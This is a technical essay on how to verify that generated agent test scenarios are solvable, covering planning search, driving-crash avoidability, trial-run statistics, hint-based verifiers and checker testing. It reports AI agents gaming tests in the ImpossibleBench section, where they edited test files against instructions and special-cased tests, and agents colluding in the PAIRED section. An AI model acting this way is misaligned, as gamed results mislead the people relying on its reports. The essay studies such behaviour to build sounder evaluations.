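Each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so n of them multiply it by up to 2ⁿ. Ten keys of different colours would give the grid as many as 16 × 2¹⁰ = 16,384 states. In an office scenario with 40 invoices, each either paid or unpaid, the invoices alone have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A program that examined a million states per second would take almost 13 days to check them all, or 36 years with 50 invoices. The number can be much smaller if the facts depend on each other. If the agent has to pay the 40 invoices in date order, only 41 combinations are reachable.

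*Classical planners* are programs for problems of this kind. Their input describes each state as a set of facts and each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, "pay invoice 12" might have the precondition that invoice 12 is approved and the effect that it is paid. Many planners use this description to estimate the remaining work, often by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. A planner can therefore find a way to pay all 40 invoices after looking at a tiny fraction of the trillion states.

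Proving that no plan exists is harder. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is usually short and anyone can check it by executing it, while a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case.

Some proofs are short, though. In the unsolvable grid, the statement "the agent is in the two left columns and has no key" is true at the start, no action can make it false, and it is false at the goal, so the agent can never reach the goal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses an argument of this form to prove that no plan costs less than a given bound, which is useful for scenarios with a budget. In the solvable grid, such a certificate could show that no plan takes fewer than ten moves.

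A proof of impossibility doesn't necessarily help anyone repair the scenario. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) criticizes certificates for this reason and instead looks at the points that every solution must pass through. In the grid, every solution requires the agent to have the key at some point, so an explanation could be that the agent can't get it. The paper also describes earlier work on "excuses", changes to a task that would make it solvable. Here, one excuse would be to move the key to the left of the wall.

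### Searching without the hidden facts

All these methods have full access to the state, so they test only whether the goal is reachable. They would accept the locked cabinet even without the note.

To test solvability, the program has to search over *belief states*. A belief state is the set of all states that fit what the agent has observed so far. In the cabinet scenario, each wrong entry removes only one code from the set, but reading the note narrows it to a single code.

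However, a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief states, which is about 4.3 billion for the small grid's 32 states. Searching over belief states is therefore practical only for small models or models with a convenient structure. For most scenarios, using a solver that receives only the agent's observations, as Luo and colleagues did, probably takes less computation.

### Building solvability into the generator

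A generator can also produce a level and its solution together. A *SAT solver* takes a list of logical conditions on yes-or-no variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. In *answer set programming*, a related method, a programmer writes rules and a solver returns sets of facts that fit them.

To generate key-and-door grids with a SAT solver, the author could define variables for the layout, such as "cell 7 is a wall" and "the key is in cell 13". Other variables describe a playthrough, such as "the agent is in cell 5 after three moves". Ten moves require 11 × 16 = 176 variables for the agent's position and 11 for whether it has the key. The conditions require the agent to be in exactly one cell at a time, move only to adjacent cells or wait, never enter a wall, enter the door only with the key, and end at the goal. Any layout the solver returns comes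 with a solution of at most ten moves. If the solver proves that no values work, no layout of this kind has a solution within ten moves, although longer solutions may exist.

Game researchers have used constraint solvers for years, with varying guarantees. *General Video Game AI* (2018) describes a level generator based on answer set programming. Its rules constrained what a level contained, for example by limiting some objects to one per level, but the evidence that levels could be won came from automated players. Finding a good set of rules took a long time, but the rules could then produce many levels as fast as simple generators that offered no guarantee. Presumably these later levels were not all played, so the evidence that any particular one could be won was indirect.

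Sturgeon, the generator behind *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus*, includes a playthrough in the constraints for each solvable level and requires it to end with the level completed, so every solvable level has a stored solution. Sturgeon can pass the same constraints to several kinds of solver, including SAT and answer set solvers. It can also produce unsolvable levels by requiring that no path leads from the start to the goal.

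The guarantee covers only what the constraints describe. If the author forgot to specify that the door needs a key, the solver would return levels whose solutions fail in the game.

### Collisions that nobody could avoid

Developers of automated cars often look for failures with an adversarial search, which adjusts the movements of other vehicles until the car under test crashes. If the car could not have avoided the crash, the scenario is unsolvable and the crash is not evidence of a fault in the car. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that generators that aim only for collisions fail to separate crashes that the system should have avoided from crashes that no reasonable driving could have prevented.

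The test that needs the least computation compares the distance to the obstacle with the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 20 + 33.3, or about 53 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent the collision, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 12.6 m/s.

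Swerving might still work. After the reaction time, the car has 20 metres left, which it covers in one second at full speed. Moving two metres sideways in that second requires a lateral acceleration of about 4 m/s², which is feasible on a dry road if the next lane is free. The stopping-distance test can therefore show that a crash was avoidable, but not that it was unavoidable.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to generate collisions in a driving simulator. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough distance to stop. It calculates stopping distance using braking at 6.5 m/s², a margin of 1.5 metres and no reaction time. At 20 m/s this comes to 32 metres, so it would count the collision with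 the pedestrian as avoidable by braking.

By this test, 39.80% of collisions were avoidable in one setup and 80.27% in another, where the test car followed a different speed policy. Ghazal and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic and its results as weak evidence. It can also be too strict, because it misses crashes that the car could have avoided only by slowing down more than two seconds beforehand.

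Regulators have to draw this line too. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It prohibits an active system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one.

An annex to the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable scenarios by simulating a competent and careful human driver. It covers a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead leaving the lane, and a vehicle ahead braking suddenly. One of its two driver models only brakes. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

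The regulation doesn't apply this model to pedestrians, but applying its numbers to a stationary obstacle allows a comparison:

| Assumptions | Delay before braking | Full deceleration | Distance to stop from 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 53 m |
| Ghazal and colleagues | none | 6.5 m/s² | 32 m, including the margin |
| UN braking model | 1.15 s, then 0.6 s to build up | 7.6 m/s² | 55 m |

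*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines a scenario as preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would have a more than 50% chance of preventing the collision. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, every cut-in with a gap of more than 20 metres counts as preventable.

A human standard is reasonable for deciding what a car must do, but it is too strict as a test of solvability. According to the UN annex, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a careful human couldn't. The rules are also expanding beyond lane keeping. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, including a shared validation method.

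### Finding an escape route

Instead of applying a formula, a program can search for a path that avoids the crash. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, introduced a system called STRIVE that does this in a second optimisation:

1. It takes a short recorded traffic scene and adjusts the other vehicles' movements until one of them hits the test car. A model trained on real traffic penalises implausible movements.
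2. It then keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and adjusts the test car's path to avoid every collision while still driving plausibly.
3. If it can't find such a path, it discards the scenario.

STRIVE found a solution for 82.4% of the collisions with a car that replayed its recorded route and 86.8% of those with a rule-based driving program. Some of the remaining collisions may also be avoidable, because an optimisation can get stuck before finding a solution.

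The rule-based program couldn't change lanes. Most of the head-on and rear-end scenarios used to tune it ended in a collision under every setting that Rempe and colleagues tried. A filter that used this program to test solvability would have discarded the scenarios that exposed this flaw.

A more serious weakness is that STRIVE's second optimisation uses the other vehicles' entire future paths, so the test car can start to swerve before the danger is visible. The solution can therefore depend on information that the system being tested has no way to learn.

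*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts when the test car may respond. If the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, for example, the attack counts as observable from the moment that vehicle starts braking at more than 2 m/s², provided the braking lasts at least 0.4 seconds. The test car must then hold its original course for another 0.6 seconds. The scenario is avoidable if, after that, some path within the car's physical limits stays on the road and avoids every collision except being hit from behind.

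The 0.6-second delay is shorter than the 1.15 seconds that the driver in the UN model needs to start braking. At 20 m/s, a car travels 11 metres in the extra 0.55 seconds. The escape path also still benefits from some hindsight, because the program that computes it has access to the attacker's later movements. Zeng and colleagues therefore also test each scenario with a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information. Their system, which drafts scenarios from written descriptions, produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent.

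*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) instead has an expert controller drive through each generated attack in the simulator. If the controller reacts only to what has happened so far, a successful drive is good evidence that the scenario is solvable. If the controller crashes, the scenario may still be solvable but too hard for that controller.

*SaFeR* (2026) comes closer to an exhaustive search. It aims to identify the "largest feasible region", the set of all states from which some way of driving avoids a collision. A generator that stays within this region never creates an unavoidable crash. But *SaFeR* estimates the region from simulated drives in which the car follows a fixed policy, and these reveal only part of it. A filter based on the estimate would therefore reject some scenarios in which a collision is avoidable.

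*CriticalScenes* (2026) outputs every scenario with a path that avoids the collision by braking or steering, so that developers can use the path to train a driving program. It rejects a moving head-on threat if no feasible steering response exists.

Robot scenarios raise the same problem, since positions and speeds are continuous and a search can't check every state. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* notes that planning is undecidable in general when a system combines continuous change with discrete steps, so no program can give a correct verdict in every case. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a beaker from a crowded bench, and a motion planner tries random movements to find a way to it. If the planner finds none in an hour, the beaker might be blocked, or the only gap might be so narrow that the planner missed it. Simple geometry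 can sometimes show that the task is impossible. For example, an arm with a reach of 0.9 metres can't touch a beaker 1.2 metres from its base.

### Scenarios that should be impossible

Some evaluators want impossible scenarios because they reveal what a system does when honest work can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses them to measure cheating on programming tasks. It uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to change the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. The agent is told to give the specification priority over the tests, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

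There are two kinds of change. A "one-off" change alters a single expected value, for example by requiring f(2) to equal 5 when the correct answer is 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

Zhong and colleagues check the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects, by running the new tests on the original fix and on the unrepaired code. Both must fail. If the original fix still passes, the change had no effect. If the unrepaired code passes, the altered test might accidentally require the buggy behaviour. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

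The check doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Suppose the task is to return the names of a file's authors in any order, but the original test requires one particular order. A one-off change could make the test require a different order. The original fix and the unrepaired code would both fail, but an honest solution could still pass, and the benchmark would count it as cheating. Conflicting changes are safer because no ordinary function returns two different values for the same input.

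Zhong and colleagues couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench, their other source of tasks, because it lacks standard solutions. But GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from that benchmark, and a strong model would probably have passed more if many of them had been solvable by honest means. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench.

These passes also show that the tests are "impossible" only if agents are limited to permitted actions. Some agents edited the test files, although they had been instructed not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often a test called a function so that the function could return different answers. A search program that included these actions in its model would correctly report that the tests could be passed. Hiding the test files reduced successful cheating to almost zero.

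An impossible scenario also needs a correct response available to the agent, such as flagging the fault. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Without this option, the score partly reflects how an agent behaves when it has no accepted way to report the problem.

### When the model doesn't match the environment

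A search tests a model of the scenario, and the scenario itself may behave differently. Wang and Abdulaziz face a similar difficulty when they translate planning problems into another formalism that has good tools for proving impossibility. A proof in that formalism applies to the original problem only if the translation and the software that performs it are correct. A computer-checked proof can rule out mistakes in the translation, but it can't show that the original planning problem accurately describes a real program or robot.

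Suppose the office scenario requires the agent to pay 40 invoices. If the model leaves out a limit on how often the agent can call the payment service, the search may return a plan that fails in practice. The filter can catch this by running the plan in the real environment through the agent's own tools, as it would replay a reference solution.

It is harder to catch the mistake when a search wrongly finds a task impossible. Suppose the budget is 30 steps and the model allows only one payment per step. The search will prove that the task is impossible, but the real payment service might have a function that pays all the invoices at once, which the model omits. The search produces no plan to run, so nothing exposes the mistake. A filter should therefore send such scenarios to a person or a capable agent before discarding them.

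Searching the real environment would avoid the mismatch. The program would save a snapshot, try an action, record the result and restore the snapshot. But at one second per action, a million actions would take almost 12 days. A language-model agent with a command line can also type any text, so the program can't list all the available actions. It might still find a solution, but it couldn't prove that there is none. For most agent scenarios, trial runs by capable models are the practical alternative.

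## Estimating solvability from trial runs

In a *trial run*, a model attempts a scenario before anyone uses it for testing. One genuine success shows that the scenario can be completed, but failures may only mean that the model isn't good enough.

### What makes a success genuine

A successful trial run is good evidence that a task is solvable only if the model had the same information and tools as the system that will take the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. While the agents had internet access, one model copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Its earlier successes on the other 114 showed that it could download a fix, but they are little evidence that an agent can work one out from the instruction.

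When a scenario has few possible answers, a model can pass by guessing even if the scenario is unsolvable. Suppose a scenario asks whether a manager approved an invoice, but the generator did not create the approval record. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so five runs have a 97% chance of including at least one success. For scenarios like this, a filter should compare the pass rate with the rate for guessing, or check that the successful run found the record.

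### What repeated failures show

Suppose a model completes a sound scenario 5% of the time, and its runs are independent. The chance that it fails all 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A filter that required at least one success in 20 runs would throw away more than a third of such scenarios.

The same calculation shows which pass rates are compatible with a series of failures. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the pass rate. After 20 failures, the model's pass rate could be zero, but 10% is also plausible.

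| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the pass rate | Chance of this result if the pass rate is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 8 | 31% | 66% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |

Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a few failed runs. *AOI* (2026), a paper on agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, ran its system five times on each of 86 tasks. The system never solved 29 of them, and *AOI* calls these "hard capability boundaries" that more sampling would not overcome. But a system that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. The system solved another 27 tasks only once or twice in five runs, so it could probably solve some of the 29 occasionally too.

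In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent solved none of 83 tasks in eight runs each. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs per task between them and solved seven of the tasks, with 10 successes in 664 runs. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because about as many would be expected from the original agent. It describes "never" solving a task as "a statement about our runs".

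The upper bound also applies only to one model with one set of tools and one budget. A model that can't read French could fail a sound scenario in French a thousand times. Extra runs would give a better estimate of that model's pass rate, but testing a model that reads French would show much faster whether the scenario can be solved.

Failing all 20 runs is weaker evidence that a scenario is broken when the generator is meant to produce harder scenarios. Suppose that, of 1,000 scenarios, 100 are broken and always fail, 100 are sound but hard enough that the model passes them only 5% of the time, and the model passes the other 800 half the time. All 100 broken scenarios and about 36 of the hard ones would fail every run, so about 74% of the scenarios with no successes would be broken. If 500 scenarios were hard and 100 were still broken, about 179 of the hard ones would fail every run, and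 the broken share would drop to about 36%.

Reading the failed runs can reveal more than counting them. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and agent software on all 731 tasks of the original benchmark. A language model then read each failed run and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which an earlier audit of the task files had missed. In one, the instruction was to fall back on the name of a directory, so two of the combinations reported `Sample.app`. The expected answer was `Sample`, because the reference solution removed the `.app` ending, a step the instruction didn't mention.

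The cost of trial runs varies a lot. The production record of Terminal-Bench 3 lists about 25,900 agent runs and $105,933 in spending, or about $4 per run. At that rate, 20 runs cost about $80. In *A Matter of TASTE*, where agents handle shorter customer-service conversations, the average run cost between 2 and 49 cents, depending on the model. A filter that requires only one success can stop as soon as it gets one, which takes two runs on average if the pass rate is 50%.

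### How many successes to require

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate computers, has several different agents attempt each task. It treats a success as evidence that the task is solvable and uses the success rate to measure difficulty. Requiring only one success rejects the fewest sound scenarios, but a single lucky guess or checker error can cause a broken scenario to be accepted.

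*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires more agreement. It keeps a candidate task only if at least two of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) solve it when given complete information. *Agent-World* (2026), another task generator, requires one agent to reach a consistent answer in at least two of five runs.

The table below compares these rules, assuming that every run is independent and has the same chance of passing.

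| Rule | Kept if the pass rate is 5% | Kept if it is 30% | Kept if it is 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success in 20 runs | 64% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| At least one of three models, one run each | 14% | 66% | 94% |
| At least two of three models, one run each | 0.7% | 22% | 65% |
| At least two successes in five runs | 2% | 47% | 91% |

The 5% column applies both to a hard but sound scenario and to a broken one that the checker wrongly passes 5% of the time. No rule that only counts successes can distinguish them. Requiring two of three models to succeed rejects almost all the broken scenarios, but it also rejects more than three quarters of the sound scenarios that each model solves 30% of the time.

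The effect is visible in Bao and colleagues' figures. On the operating-system tasks, Llama passed 40.97%, GPT-4o 29.17% and Gemini 25.69%. These percentages all fit a pool of 144 tasks, of which Llama would have solved 59. The filter kept 41 tasks, so it must have discarded at least 18 that Llama had solved.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. If a checker contains a wrong answer that most models also tend to give, two out of three models will often give that answer.

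Bao and colleagues wanted the filter to ensure that later failures wouldn't come from unsolvable tasks. But their benchmark tests how agents handle faulty instructions, and they added the faults, such as a changed value or background assumption, after filtering. The trial runs therefore show only that the original tasks were solvable. If a fault removes a necessary value and the agent can't ask for it, the altered task may be impossible.

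Faults in the values cut scores on the database and operating-system tasks by about half on average when agents couldn't ask questions. Letting them question a simulated user who had the original request raised the models' scores by 11 to 24 percentage points. So part of the drop probably came from missing information that no agent could have supplied.

### Pass-rate bands

A generator can also aim for a range of pass rates. Prime Intellect does this with its database tasks, such as the spa bookings. Each family of tasks has up to five tiers of increasing difficulty, and GPT-5 mini attempts each tier 20 times. If the model's pass rate falls outside the target range, the generator revises the task and tries again. Prime Intellect later ran a stronger model, GLM-5.1, 50 times on each task.

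| Tier | Target band | Average for GPT-5 mini | Average for GLM-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.757 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.407 | 0.863 |
| 4 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.251 | 0.792 |

GPT-5 mini averaged 0.251 on the hardest tier, above the band's upper limit of 0.2, although Prime Intellect describes its results as falling within the bands. Some tasks must therefore have been too easy for the tier. Chance may partly explain this, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. A task with a true pass rate of 30% gets four or fewer successes in 20 runs about 24% of the time, which would put it in the hardest band. Since the generator keeps revising a task until the result fits, it would keep some tasks that scored low by chance, and a new set of runs would then give a higher average.

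A bigger problem is that the hardest band includes zero successes, so it doesn't separate impossible tasks from those that are only hard for GPT-5 mini. When GPT-5 mini fails a task in all 20 runs, the only evidence of solvability before the stronger model's runs is the replay of the stored solution. That replay doesn't show that an agent could find the information the solution uses.

The results for GLM-5.1 fill much of this gap. No task can have a pass rate above 1, so an average of 0.792 means that at least 79.2% of the tasks had at least one success. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 mini's average shows only that at least 25.1% of the tasks had one. GLM-5.1's median pass rate in the hardest tier was 0.98, so it passed half of that tier's tasks almost every time.

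However, GLM-5.1 also wrote the tasks, so it could pass by repeating the mistakes it made when writing them. A success by an unrelated model would be better evidence that a task is solvable.

A low pass rate doesn't show why agents fail, either. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues calculated average pass rates for tasks that were submitted to Terminal-Bench 3 but rejected by reviewers. Ambiguous or underspecified tasks averaged 0.17, and broken or inconsistent ones averaged 0.18. Both figures fall in Prime Intellect's hardest band. Because the averages are above zero, agents must have passed some of these defective tasks, and a rule requiring only one success would have kept those tasks. The categories are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the review discussions.

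A task with a middling pass rate can still have an unclear instruction. In one spa task, a customer wants a gentle massage with "nothing too hard on the pressure". GLM-5.1 passed this task 66% of the time, and GPT-5 mini passed it 55% of the time, which was well inside the target band. In almost all of GLM-5.1's failures, it chose a massage known for gentle, flowing motions that the database lists as medium pressure, while the checker accepts only light pressure. Prime Intellect considers this a mistake by the model, but a customer who said those words might be happy with medium pressure.

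Testing difficulty and solvability separately is clearer. *SKT* (2026), which generates tasks for training agents to use supplied skills, sets only an upper limit on the pass rate and sends tasks that are too easy back for repair. It replays the reference solution as evidence that a task can be solved.

### Attempts with hints

Another way to deal with failures on hard tasks is to make the trial run easier than the real test. *A Matter of TASTE* does this with a *verifier agent*, a language model that attempts each customer-service task with partial hints. The hints come from the reference solution, which is a list of tool calls with their arguments, such as a customer's identifier or an amount of money. The agent sees these calls in shuffled order, with some of the arguments hidden. It must work out the correct order, get the missing values from the simulated customer or the database, and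 bring the database to the correct final state.

The paper explains why it gives the agent hints but not the complete list of calls. An agent with the complete list could copy the calls without engaging with the customer, which would make the test little better than a replay. Without any hints, a capable agent might fail a sound task because the task is difficult.

In the published setup, the program hides 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up, so a call with one to three arguments loses one and a call with four loses two. The verifier agent, Gemini 3 Flash, gets two attempts. Each run costs about 8 cents, so the check costs far less than 20 unaided runs of a stronger model.

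The paper measured the verifier agent's accuracy using tasks from τ²-Bench, a benchmark written largely by hand, and a later corrected version of that benchmark. It counted a task as sound if the corrected version left it unchanged, and as broken if the correction changed an action or substantially rewrote the instruction. It excluded tasks with minor corrections.

| | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
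| Tasks | 50 | 86 |
| Broken tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Precision: share of accepted tasks that were sound | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Recall: share of sound tasks that the verifier agent accepted | 0.75 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that the verifier agent wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound airline tasks and 13 of the 77 sound retail tasks. It accepted none of the broken airline tasks but apparently accepted two of the nine broken retail tasks.

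The precision overstates how well the verifier agent detects broken tasks, because most of the tasks were sound. Accepting every task without checking would have given a precision of 0.84 for airline and 0.90 for retail. The false-accept rate is more informative, but it is based on only 17 broken tasks. The verifier accepted two of them, or 12%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. The same verifier would have lower precision with a generator that produces a larger share of broken tasks.

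The paper also looked at the 15 tasks in its finished benchmark (one airline, seven retail and seven telecom) that none of its 11 pairings of an agent and a simulated customer had solved. A manual check found that all 15 were valid and that the agents had made mistakes. In Terminal-Bench 3, by contrast, more than a third of the unsolved tasks failed the audit. One likely reason for the difference is that most of TASTE's broken tasks had already failed its earlier checks. The manual check covered only tasks that every agent failed, so it could not find broken tasks that some agents passed.

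A success with hints shows that the goal is reachable and that the agent could recover the hidden values, but not that an agent could have found the values the hints gave away. In the locked-cabinet scenario, suppose the reference call has two arguments, the name of the cabinet and the code 418207, and the program hides one of them. If it hides the code, the verifier agent searches the office, finds no note and fails, as it should. If it hides the name, the agent copies the code from the hint and opens the lock, so the unsolvable scenario passes. A filter could prevent this by hiding each argument in at least one attempt and requiring every attempt to succeed.

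The list of calls can also hide an incomplete instruction. Suppose the checker requires a refund, but the generator left it out of the simulated customer's instructions. The verifier agent might issue the refund because the call is on its list, while the tested system would have no reason to. To catch this, the filter would need at least one success without hints, or a separate check that the instructions call for every change the checker requires.

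Failure with hints is stronger evidence of a fault than failure without them, but the false rejects show that it isn't conclusive. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose, but did not run, a more controlled version called a hint ladder, which keeps the model, tools and budget fixed and adds planned pieces of information over repeated trials. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the original failure may have come from missing context. The scenario is probably just hard if the agent could have found that information itself, but it is broken if the information appears nowhere.

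### Minimal criteria and regret

Researchers who generate training environments for agents had to solve a similar problem before language models could attempt such tasks. An agent learns little from an environment that is too easy or impossible, so the generator needs a way to avoid both.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) creates environments and trains an agent in each one. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) explains how POET selects the environments. An environment can produce altered copies only if its agent scores above a threshold. POET then removes copies that are too hard or too easy by applying a *minimal criterion*, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the agent's score.

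The lower limit excludes environments in which the agent makes no progress, which a band reaching down to zero would include. But the limit applies to a graded score, and a good partial score doesn't prove that the goal is reachable. A walking robot that earns points for distance could meet the criterion on a course that ends in an uncrossable gap.

POET's results also show that failed trial runs are weak evidence that an environment is unsolvable. POET produced very difficult environments together with agents that could solve them. New agents trained for those environments on a sequence of gradually harder courses failed to solve them. A filter that relied on the new agents would have rejected environments with known solutions.

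*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which compares the scores of two learning agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. PAIRED is meant to train the protagonist. An agent's *regret* in an environment is the best score any agent could get there minus its own score. The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead and estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The generator receives this difference as its reward, so it learns to make environments that the antagonist can complete and the protagonist can't.

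The table compares this with a simpler reward that depends only on the protagonist doing badly. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0.

| Environment | Antagonist's average | Protagonist's average | Regret | Reward for the protagonist doing badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The generator earns the most from the impossible environment under the simpler reward, but from the hard, solvable one under regret. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that the simpler reward gives the generator an incentive to make environments excessively hard or impossible. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that an unsolvable level can never have regret above zero, so the generator gains no reward by producing one.

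The web-navigation paper estimates regret from several runs, as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The antagonist therefore needs only one success, which is enough to prove that the environment is solvable. But the estimate can suggest a difference in ability where there is none. If both agents pass 10% of the time and each gets ten runs, the antagonist's best score will average about 0.65, for an estimated regret of about 0.55. The environment is still solvable, so this error distorts the measure of difficulty but doesn't let impossible environments through.

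Regret also depends on the antagonist being good enough. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes PAIRED as avoiding levels that are overly difficult or unsolvable. The method treats the two alike because a level that is too hard for the antagonist has zero regret, just as an impossible one does. The web-navigation paper adds that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator can't train the protagonist any further.

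PAIRED's incentives have another weakness. The generator gets a reward for helping the antagonist succeed, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agents learned to collude as a result. For example, a generator could mark the right path with a signal that only the antagonist had learned to follow. High regret would then not show that the protagonist had a fair chance. Using GLM-5.1 both to write tasks and to attempt them carries a related risk, although nobody rewarded it for helping itself.

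Training a second agent also takes a lot of computation. *PACE* (2026) describes Prioritized Level Replay, which avoids this by storing earlier levels and choosing among them according to a score calculated from past runs. But dropping the second agent also removes the direct evidence that another agent completed the level.

To use regret without training anything, a filter for test scenarios can run a strong model and a weak model on each scenario and compare their scores. A large difference suggests that the scenario is solvable but hard for the weaker model. In Prime Intellect's hardest tier, the models' average scores differ by 0.54, but the filter would need the difference for each task.

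This doesn't work for scenarios meant to challenge the strongest available model, because there is no stronger model for comparison, and requiring that some model solve each one would remove the tasks that matter most. A person can take the stronger model's place. After Dan and colleagues' engineers repaired an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

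## Testing whether the scoring program is right

Replays and trial runs both rely on the checker to determine which runs succeeded, so a checker that passes wrong work or fails right work makes their results wrong too. A successful replay does little to rule out either error, because it runs the checker on only two states, and agents will leave the scenario in many others.

### A checker that ignores unwanted bookings

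Prime Intellect's checker for the simplest spa task goes through the appointments one at a time. As soon as it finds a booking for Sarah's Swedish massage, it returns 1.0 without checking the rest.

| What the agent books | Is it what Sarah asked for? | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | no | 0.0 |
| A facial instead of the massage | no | 0.0 |
| The massage with therapist T1 | yes | 1.0 |
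| The massage with another available massage therapist | yes | 1.0 |
| The massage, a facial and a manicure | no | 1.0 |

The last row is an error. The program needs only one match, so extra appointments never turn a pass into a failure. They would matter to a real spa, since each booking makes a therapist unavailable to other customers. The reference solution books only the massage, so replaying it never tests the program on a state with extra bookings.

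The mistake is common. The checklist that Zhu and colleagues wrote for benchmark builders requires a checker to examine the parts of the state that should stay the same as well as those that should change. WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, fail this requirement.

### Five tests

A filter can look for both errors by running the checker on examples whose correct verdict is settled in advance.

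| Test | Correct result | Error it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Null and careless agents | the checker fails them | passes wrong work |
| The reference solution with one requirement broken | the checker fails it | passes wrong work |
| Several independently written correct solutions | the checker passes them | fails right work |
| Changes of wording or order that shouldn't matter | the verdict stays the same | usually, fails right work |
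| A search for answers within the agent's reach | nothing turns up | passes an agent that copied or cheated |

Carrying out a fixed list of actions costs about as much as a replay. Most of the expense is in writing the independent solutions.

### Null and careless agents

Besides the null agent, a filter can run a careless agent, which does something crude that nobody would accept as completing the task, such as copying out the whole database.

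The null agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks because the agent must refuse some requests, and the checker passes those as long as the database is unchanged. It scored 6% on the retail tasks for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues also ran a careless agent that outputs all the data, which scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. The extra points came from tasks where the checker searches for a piece of database text anywhere in the agent's reply.

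The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has the same fault. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of them, the checker requires only that the database stay unchanged, so the null agent gets full marks.

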